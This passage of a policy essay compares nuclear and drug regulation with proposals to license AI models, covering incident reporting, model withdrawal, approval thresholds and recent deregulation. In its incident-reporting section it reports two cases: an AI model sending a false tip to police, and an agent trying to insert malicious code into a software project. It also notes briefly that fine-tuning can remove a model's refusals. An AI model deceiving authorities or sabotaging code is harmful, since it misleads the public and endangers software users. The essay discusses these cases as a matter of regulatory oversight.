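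A report is most useful if somebody works out how close the plant came to an accident. The NRC has done this since 1979, partly in response to the Lewis review. Take the illustrative plant with two diesels, each of which fails one time in 20, and a 1 in 10 chance that outside power does not return in time. One day the power fails while one diesel is in pieces for repair. The other diesel starts and nothing happens. But the chance of core damage that day was

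1/20 × 1/10 = 1/200

The NRC calls an event a significant precursor if that chance was at least 1 in 1,000, so it would treat this uneventful day as a serious warning.

In March 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a hole about six inches deep in the lid of the reactor vessel. Only a steel lining less than half an inch thick still held back the pressure. The NRC's resident inspectors had missed the damage. The agency had suspected cracks in that part of the plant and considered ordering an early shutdown to look for them, but it let the owner run the reactor until February. Its inspector general later concluded that the NRC had in effect demanded absolute proof of danger before it would shut a plant down.

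To get a licence for a new nuclear plant, the owner has to provide reasonable assurance that it is safe. Once the plant is running, the burden of proof can be almost reversed without any change in the law, because closing the plant costs its owner a great deal and officials want to be sure it is unsafe before they order that. AI regulators would face the same pressure once millions of people relied on a model.

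### Required upgrades

When the NRC learns of a weakness, it can order a backfit. The court struck down the NRC's backfitting rule in 1987 but upheld the clearer one that replaced it. *Backfitting Guidelines* (Allison, Conran and Trottier, 1990) explains that under the new rule the NRC disregards cost when a plant needs a backfit for adequate protection or to comply with existing requirements, though it must still document its reasons. Any other backfit must make the plant substantially safer and be worth its cost. After Fukushima, the NRC relied on adequate protection to order portable pumps, generators and other equipment for every plant, in case a disaster disabled the permanent ones.

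Reactor owners told the NRC in 1989 that its staff sometimes treated optional requests as requirements. They also worried that the NRC would see them as uncooperative if they appealed. A regulator with so much power over a company can get its way informally, which is quick but leaves no decision for a court to review.

### Adverse events and Vioxx

The postmarketing rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2018) require drug companies to report side effects, and to do so within 15 days if a side effect is both serious and unexpected. Reporting is voluntary for doctors and patients, and many do not report, so the FDA cannot calculate how often a side effect occurs from the reports alone. The reports are most useful for detecting harms that are rare and striking. If a healthy young woman's liver fails a week after she starts a new pill, her doctor will suspect the pill.

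They work badly for common illnesses, as the case of rofecoxib shows. The FDA approved this arthritis painkiller, which Merck sold as Vioxx, in May 1999. It was supposed to be gentler on the stomach than older drugs. Many people who take arthritis drugs are old enough to be at risk of heart attacks anyway, so a doctor whose patient had one would have had little reason to blame the painkiller.

The first strong warning came from a trial in 2000. Half of its roughly 8,000 patients took Vioxx and half took naproxen, an older painkiller. The Vioxx group had fewer serious stomach problems but 20 heart attacks, against 4 in the naproxen group. Merck argued that naproxen had protected the heart. The trial could not settle the question because nobody in it took a placebo. The warning reached the label only in April 2002, after long negotiations between Merck and the FDA.

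A placebo trial finally gave the answer, although Merck had started it for another reason, to see whether Vioxx prevented growths in the bowel. Among its 2,586 patients, 46 on Vioxx had a heart attack, a stroke or a similar problem, against 26 on the placebo. That works out at 1.50 and 0.78 cases for every 100 patients treated for a year. If a million similar patients took the same dose for a year, the drug would cause about

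(1.50 − 0.78) / 100 × 1,000,000 = 7,200

extra cases. Merck withdrew Vioxx in September 2004, more than five years after its approval. By then about 20 million Americans had taken it.

The FDA did not order the withdrawal. It can revoke an approval, but normally has to offer the company a hearing first, so most withdrawals happen because the company gives in or changes its mind. In 2007 Congress strengthened the agency's powers to require safety studies and new warnings after approval.

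Promised studies still arrive slowly. Carpenter and Ezell cite research by Thomas Moore and Curt Furberg on the drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had fulfilled 26 (31 per cent) of their 85 commitments to carry out follow-up studies. They had submitted another 8 for FDA review, and 51 were outstanding. Some of those studies may have needed more than five years. But companies also have less reason to hurry after approval, because they no longer lose sales with every month of delay and a quick study might produce bad news. A regulator that wants the results should make the approval expire if the company doesn't deliver them.

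### Reporting AI incidents

Some AI developers now have reporting duties too. The table compares two that are in force with those for reactors and drugs.

| Who must report | What | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| US reactor owners | Emergencies and other listed events | 1 hour for an emergency, 4 or 8 hours for many others |
| US drug companies | Serious and unexpected side effects | 15 days after learning of them |
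| Frontier developers under California law | Critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that injures someone | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Developers of the most capable models under EU law | Serious incidents, such as a death or major damage to infrastructure | Without undue delay; a voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days |

New York's law will add a 72-hour deadline when it takes effect in January 2027.

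These deadlines are sensible, but they start only when the developer knows about the incident. In July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). A false tip that hurt nobody would probably fall outside both AI duties in the table. Even a broader duty with a one-hour deadline would have had no effect until Anthropic noticed what the model had done.

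Reactor owners have to test their backup equipment on a schedule, so they often find a fault before it matters. AI rules could likewise require developers to search their records for incidents. A developer that hosts its model on computers it controls is better placed to do this than a drug company, because it can log every request. It can then count both failures and total uses and calculate a failure rate, which the FDA usually lacks for drugs. But the logs may show that a model explained how to make a poison without showing whether anybody made it.

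Outsiders could help monitor AI systems if they could tell when they were dealing with one. A patient knows which pill she took, but the police had no obvious way to tell that the tip came from an AI. Developers could make their agents identify themselves to the websites they use and provide a way to contact the company.

Near-accidents will be harder to use for AI than for reactors. In the UK AI Security Institute's July incident, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project, and the maintainer refused it. An analyst judging how close this came to disaster would need to know how many other maintainers would have refused the code, and what it would have done if accepted. Nobody has the failure rates needed to calculate this. A regulator can still collect such cases and look for patterns, which the NRC failed to do before Three Mile Island.

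### Withdrawing a model

A developer can withdraw a hosted model in minutes, as Anthropic did with Fable in June. It can also take milder steps, such as adding a filter, switching off a tool or restricting the model to customers it has vetted. Any of these steps may harm businesses that depend on the model.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download, copy and run them on their own computers, and the developer cannot withdraw those copies. In 1937 FDA inspectors recovered most of the Elixir Sulfanilamide because Massengill had shipped a fixed number of bottles and knew where it had sent them. By contrast, someone who downloads a model can make a thousand copies the same day. If the developer asks people to delete a dangerous model, those who keep it are likely to include people who want it because it is dangerous.

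The harm from a fault depends on how often it occurs and how long people keep using the model. Suppose a developer discovers a fault two months after release. If the model is hosted, the developer withdraws it and the harm stops. If the weights are public, people might keep using the model for 36 months. With the same amount of use each month, the public model does 18 times as much harm, so its failure rate would have to be 18 times lower to match the hosted model's total. By the rule of three, 3,000 tests without a failure support a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, and supporting a rate 18 times lower would take 54,000 such tests.

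More tests of the same kind are not enough, because users can also change a published model. They can remove the filters around it and, with some further training, can usually stop it from refusing dangerous requests. A developer that wants to publish weights therefore has to show that the model would be acceptably safe without these safeguards, after skilled testers have fine-tuned it for the most harmful uses they can think of.

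Publishing a model's weights lets outside researchers study it closely, and users do not have to depend on one company to keep it running. If equally capable weights are already public, another set may add little risk. But a regulator who approves publication cannot correct a mistake later, so it makes sense to require separate approvals for hosting and publication. A developer could host the model for a year before applying to publish it. The record from that year would show accidents and common kinds of misuse, although only for a model with its safeguards still in place. Thieves can also steal a hosted model's weights and make them public, so a licence that relies on the power to withdraw a model has to require good security.

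## The costs and errors of licensing

A regulator can err by approving something dangerous or by refusing something safe, which denies it to the people it would have helped. The first mistake gets far more attention. Patients who had heart attacks on Vioxx could sue Merck, but a patient who dies while a good drug is under review may never hear of it.

### When approval is worth the risk

Suppose a product has a probability p of being dangerous. If it is safe, approving it brings a benefit B, which people lose if the regulator refuses. If it is dangerous, approving it does harm H. On average, approval is worthwhile when the expected benefit is larger than the expected harm:

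(1 − p) × B > p × H

Adding p × B to both sides gives B > p × (B + H), so the regulator should approve when

p < B / (B + H)

If H equals B, the limit is 1/2, so she should approve any product that is more likely to be safe than dangerous. If H is a thousand times B, the limit is 1/1,001, or about 0.1 per cent.

A regulator may need a very good test to get p below a low limit. If 1 in 100 new AI models is dangerous, and a test passes every safe model but misses a tenth of the dangerous ones, then out of 10,000 models, 9,900 safe ones and 10 dangerous ones pass. A model that has passed therefore has a 10 in 9,910 chance of being dangerous, or about 1 in 1,000, which is roughly the limit when H is a thousand times B.

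The table repeats the calculation for other values of H. The last column gives the number of dangerous models testers would have to catch in a row, by the rule of three, to show that the test was good enough.

| H compared with B | Approve if p is below | Dangerous models the test may miss | Dangerous models to catch in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | All of them | None |
| 1,000 times | 0.1% | 1 in 10 | 30 |
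| 1 million times | 0.0001% | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |

Nobody has 30,000 dangerous models to try a test on. Researchers can build flawed models on purpose, but these may be easier to catch than models that go wrong by accident. If the harm H is infinite, as some people would say of human extinction, the limit falls to zero and no test could justify approval.

Critics of licensing reply that B is also enormous for AI. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an essay responding to Kevin Hassett's remarks in May 2026, argues that delaying a frontier model could slow progress across the whole economy. A larger B raises the limit, which depends only on the ratio of H to B. Suppose a dangerous model would do $2.5 trillion of harm and a review takes three months. If a safe model would be worth $10 billion a year, the delay costs $2.5 billion and the limit is 0.1 per cent. At $1 trillion a year,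 the delay costs $250 billion and the limit rises to about 9 per cent.

People who agree about the danger can therefore disagree about whether to approve the model. But B should include only the value the new model adds beyond existing models, which may be much less than the value of AI as a whole.

### What drug regulation has cost

The number of new drugs introduced in the United States fell sharply after Congress passed the 1962 amendments. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical entities (drugs with a formula that nobody had sold before) a year from 1951 to 1962, and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970.

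Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, estimated how much of the fall was due to the amendments. Using data from 1948 to 1962, he fitted an equation that predicted the number of new drugs mainly from the size of the drug market. The equation predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, and he attributed the whole gap between that prediction and the actual number to the amendments.

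Peltzman also looked for the waste that the law was meant to prevent. Doctors fooled by exaggerated claims should have bought less of a new drug once they had experience with it, but he found little sign of this. According to Seidman's *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, Peltzman estimated that the law saved consumers about $100 million a year on ineffective drugs, but cost them $300 million to $400 million from having fewer new drugs and less information, and another $50 million from weaker competition. He compared the net loss to a tax of 5 to 10 per cent on drug purchases.

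His critics objected mainly to the first step. In *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas point out that his equation left out everything else that might have made drugs harder to develop. Researchers might already have made the easier discoveries. Safety tests were becoming more elaborate and expensive. Thalidomide had frightened doctors and companies, and the economist Stanley Lebergott argued that they would have become more cautious even if "the entire FDA staff had gone fishing".

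Britain offers a partial check, because it did not require proof that a drug worked until 1971. The number of new drugs fell there too in the 1960s, while research spending rose, which suggests that US law was not the only cause. But many of the drugs sold in Britain came from American companies, and British companies developed drugs with the American market in mind, so US law probably reduced the British numbers as well. Grabowski and his colleagues still thought the comparison useful, partly because its known biases would understate the effect of US regulation.

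Peltzman's 1973 paper did not cover safety. At a Senate hearing that year, Senator Gaylord Nelson challenged him to name one significant drug that Britain had and the United States lacked. Peltzman said he was not a pharmacologist, but mentioned practolol and oxprenolol, two heart drugs that suited some patients with asthma better than the one American doctors could prescribe. Practolol turned out to damage some patients' eyes, and its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s, so the FDA's caution had protected Americans from it. That caution had also deprived them of oxprenolol, which stayed on sale.

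Delay can also protect patients when the regulator does not know what harm to look for. Frances Kelsey's demands for better evidence held up the US application for thalidomide long enough for reports of deformed babies to arrive from Europe. The Cato Institute (2024) cites two drug researchers who believed, perhaps rightly, that the 1962 rules would not have kept the drug off the US market, because the usual animal tests would have missed the harm.

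In other cases, delay does great harm. The paper *Peltzman Revisited* finds that the accelerated approval of Covid vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits. Each month of waiting for a vaccine did exceptional harm.

FDA officials had a personal reason to prefer delay. Alexander Schmidt, who ran the agency in the 1970s, said that Congress had held countless hearings on drugs the FDA had approved, but that he could not find one on a failure to approve a drug. Individual officials' attitudes also mattered. Seidman reports that the FDA approved no new cardiovascular drugs between 1968 and 1972. According to FDA staff, one official who could block them distrusted drug companies and thought there were already enough drugs. The agency removed some of these bottlenecks without changing the law. William Wardell, a pharmacologist who had been one of its main critics, told senators in 1974 that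 it had improved markedly.

### One error rate for every disease

Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, asked whether the usual 2.5 per cent chance of approving a useless drug suits every disease. They used data on the death and disability each disease causes to estimate the harm of rejecting a good drug, and compared it with the harm of giving patients a useless drug with side effects. They also counted the harm to patients who get the worse treatment during the trial, then looked for the trial size and approval threshold with the least total harm.

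The best chance of passing a useless drug varied widely:

| Disease | Best error rate |
|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 16.6% |
| Heart disease from high blood pressure | 8.1% |
| Usual standard | 2.5% |
| Prostate cancer | 1.2% |

Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) published a later version under the same title. The argument is convincing for individual patients. Someone with advanced pancreatic cancer loses far more if she cannot get a drug that works than if she takes one that does nothing.

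But a lower pass mark would also change which drugs companies choose to test. *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (2023) models a company that knows more about its drug than the regulator does and profits from approval even if the drug is useless. The paper assumes that the final trials cost $50 million. At an error rate of 2.5 per cent, testing a drug that the company knows to be useless pays only if approval is worth more than

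$50 million / 0.025 = $2 billion

At 27.9 per cent, the gamble pays if approval is worth about $180 million. The model leaves out lawsuits, damaged reputations and insurers who refuse to pay, which would all deter such a company. Even so, a regulator who relaxes the standard should expect weaker applications. An AI regulator should likewise expect weaker applications from developers who can run a cheap test many times and submit the best result.

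### What reactor regulation has cost

The average wait for a reactor construction permit rose from 13 months in 1966 to 37 months in 1970, according to *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, 2026). The AEC's caseload had grown sixfold, while its staff had grown by only half. Construction also slowed. At Beaver Valley in Pennsylvania, the first reactor got its operating licence six years after its construction permit. The second took 13 years, from 1974 to 1987, and was under construction during the Three Mile Island accident and the rule changes that followed.

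In the same years, demand for electricity also grew more slowly than utilities had expected, labour costs rose, and companies had trouble financing plants. In 2020, Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues found that indirect expenses, such as supervising workers, made up more than half of the increase in the cost of US plants from 1976 to 1987. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules accounted for only part of that increase.

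These studies cannot completely separate the effects of regulation from those of management. If a crew stands idle waiting for an inspector, the accounts record its idle time as a labour cost. Builders at the Vogtle plant in Georgia needed 180 small design changes, each of which had to go through the NRC's licence amendment process. Better planning would have avoided some of the changes, and a more flexible licence would have made the rest cheaper.

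Cheap natural gas and a recession did more than the NRC to end the reactor boom that utilities had planned in the 2000s. The evidence indicates that regulation made reactors slower and more expensive to build, but not that it caused most of the increase.

Refusing to license a reactor can also cause deaths if the utility burns coal instead, because coal is far more dangerous than nuclear power per unit of electricity. US law excludes this risk from the safety finding. That rule protects the plant's neighbours, but it also means the NRC does not have to count deaths from coal when deciding how strict to be.

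### Objections to an FDA for AI

The essay against an FDA for AI contrasts the 10 to 15 years it takes to develop a typical drug with the 10 to 15 months that many AI models last. This comparison exaggerates the problem, because the FDA's review takes only about ten months of that time, and AI developers can run many of their tests in days. Still, a two-month review would use up a sixth of the life of a model that lasts a year. A regulator could reduce the loss by letting selected users, such as hospitals, have the model during the review. The essay itself accepts early access for people who defend computer systems.

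Another objection is that licensing favours large companies, which can pay for lawyers and withstand long delays. Congress could exempt smaller developers, as some current bills do, or pay for the reviews. It has already told the NRC to charge developers of advanced reactors less, and in 2025 the agency set their rate at $148 per hour of staff time, less than half the usual rate. Lower fees help only a little, because applicants spend much more on their own tests than on fees. A company that can afford to train a frontier model can probably afford to test it, but the burden would be heavier for universities and small companies that adapt such models, unless the law let them rely on the original developer's evidence.

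Critics also predict regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the companies it regulates. In the late 1990s Congress heard that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) was both too soft, because it let badly run plants decline, and too harsh, because its inspectors punished owners over trivial matters. In a 1994 survey, 41 per cent of the plant employees questioned said the NRC had retaliated when they did not go along with its requests. Utilities commissioned the survey, which may have inflated the figure, but it is still too large to dismiss. Favouritism and bullying would be easier to expose if the agency had to publish reasons for its decisions and companies could appeal against them.

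A president might also use the power of approval against a company he dislikes. The Cato Institute thinks this danger is greatest for products that can create expressive content. But the president can already do this without a licensing law, as the Claude Fable episode showed. A good statute would make such abuse harder, but not by much if officials can be fired for following it.

Finally, the essay argues that requiring approval for a tool that generates speech looks like prior restraint, or censorship before publication, which US courts rarely allow. Congress could lower the risk of courts rejecting a licensing rule by basing decisions on a model's dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computers, and not on the opinions in its answers. Courts might still object, especially if developers needed a licence to publish a model's weights.

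### The loosening of 2025 and 2026

The two systems that AI proposals copy have been changing quickly. In Executive Order 14300, signed on 23 May 2025, President Trump accused the NRC of "throttling nuclear power development" and of trying to protect Americans from the most remote risks. The order gave the agency 18 months to revise all its regulations and guidance, set deadlines for licensing decisions, called for staff cuts outside reactor licensing, and told the NRC to reconsider its radiation standards. As a result, the NRC has completed or is preparing more than 25 new sets of rules.

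Some of the recent changes save time without lowering the standard of evidence. Longstreth and colleagues report that reviews of power increases at existing plants take about 40 per cent less time since NRC staff and utilities held workshops to agree on better applications and avoid duplicate analysis. The NRC also finished its technical review of TerraPower's reactor in Wyoming nine months early. If the staff ask the same questions and get the answers sooner, B goes up while p stays the same.

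The plan to drop the "as low as reasonably achievable" rule for radiation is a harder case. The NRC would keep its dose limits of 100 millirem a year for the public and 5,000 for workers, and add precautions as a worker's dose approaches the limit. McDermott (2026), in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*, quotes the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, as saying the agency is only removing ambiguity. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists replies that some permitted doses would rise. For example, the standard for radioactive emissions would go from 10 to 25 millirem a year for a hypothetical person living at the plant's boundary.

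By the usual estimate, a dose of 100,000 millirem gives a person about a 5 per cent chance of a fatal cancer. If the risk is proportional to the dose, the extra 15 millirem adds

0.05 × 15 / 100,000 = 0.0000075

or about 1 in 130,000 for each year of exposure. Real neighbours live farther away and would get less. Pappas (2026), in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?*, explains that at such low doses researchers struggle to tell whether radiation or something else caused a cancer. Neither side can therefore check the figure against actual cases.

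The old rule could also be harmful. Kathryn Higley, who heads the National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements, notes that a worker in a respirator and full protective clothing moves more slowly and may suffer heat stress, which could do more harm than a small dose of radiation. But she worries about keeping the workers' limit at 5,000 millirem, when the international recommendation is an average of 2,000. American workers have stayed well below the limit, but they did so under the old rule, so their doses are weak evidence of what workers would receive without it.

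The order also asked the NRC to look only at new risks when the Department of Energy or the Department of War had already tested a reactor. The NRC finalised its rule on such reactors on 22 October 2026 (Patel, 2026, *NRC Finalizes Rule Allowing Reactor Applicants to Use DOE, DOW Demonstration Data*). Applicants must still identify how the earlier work satisfies each NRC requirement they use it for, so another department's approval is not enough on its own. This is a sensible compromise, because ignoring good test data would waste money, while accepting the approval itself would let a department that promotes nuclear power make the safety decision.

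The FDA has moved in the same direction by making one pivotal trial the default and, in January 2026, issuing draft guidance on Bayesian trials, which combine new results with earlier evidence. *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (2026) explains that such trials can be smaller or shorter, but companies must do more work in advance to show that the design is reliable. Patients get the drug sooner at little extra risk if the earlier evidence is good, but a company that chooses this evidence selectively biases the trial in the drug's favour.

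In June 2025 the FDA also announced a priority voucher that would cut some reviews from about a year to one or two months. It offered the vouchers to companies that served national priorities, such as making drugs in the United States. A factory's location has no bearing on whether a drug works, so the vouchers allow politics to influence how long a drug waits for a decision, though not, in principle, whether the FDA approves it.

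### Who the regulator answers to

Guerra and Khlaaf, writing for the AI Now Institute, object to much of this. They argue that AI companies' demand for electricity has pressured nuclear regulators to relax established standards, and that talk of an AI race with other countries distorts cost-benefit analysis. If a reactor mainly powers a private data centre, its neighbours bear the risk while the AI company gets most of the benefit. They also criticise plans to have language models draft licensing documents, because engineers come to understand a plant's safety partly by writing the argument for it. They have a good case on both points, although they offer little evidence so far that anyone's exposure has increased.

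Political pressure can improve a regulator. In 1998 Senator Pete Domenici threatened to cut the NRC's budget by a third unless it concentrated on serious risks. The agency replaced its inspection system two years later, and both the industry and a former nuclear safety director at the Union of Concerned Scientists praised the new one. In 2024 large majorities of both parties in Congress voted to make the NRC add to its mission statement that it should not unnecessarily limit nuclear power.

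The recent pressure is different because much of it acts on the agency's own people and procedures. Trump fired Christopher Hanson, an NRC commissioner, in 2025. An executive order also put the NRC's rules under White House review. As a result, the agency can no longer show the public a draft before formally proposing it, which is how engineers and critics used to catch mistakes early. The public then has only 30 days to comment on rules that can run to hundreds of pages.

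The legal standard is still "reasonable assurance of adequate protection," and NRC staff may be applying it as carefully as ever, but an outsider cannot easily tell. If the NRC approves a reactor nine months early, the staff may have worked efficiently, or they may have been afraid to ask for more. The AEC had a similar problem in 1956, when its chairman had agreed to attend the groundbreaking for the reactor on Lake Erie before the agency finished its review. Critics had good reason to think he had prejudged the case, even if he had not.

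In the early 1970s, FDA officials had reason to fear approving a bad drug. Today, officials at both the FDA and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission have more reason to fear being slow. A president can shift the balance between these two errors this far without changing the law, and an AI agency would be at least as exposed to this pressure. The three main bills in Congress would each put the new regulator inside the Commerce Department, which also promotes American exports and whose secretary the president can fire at will.
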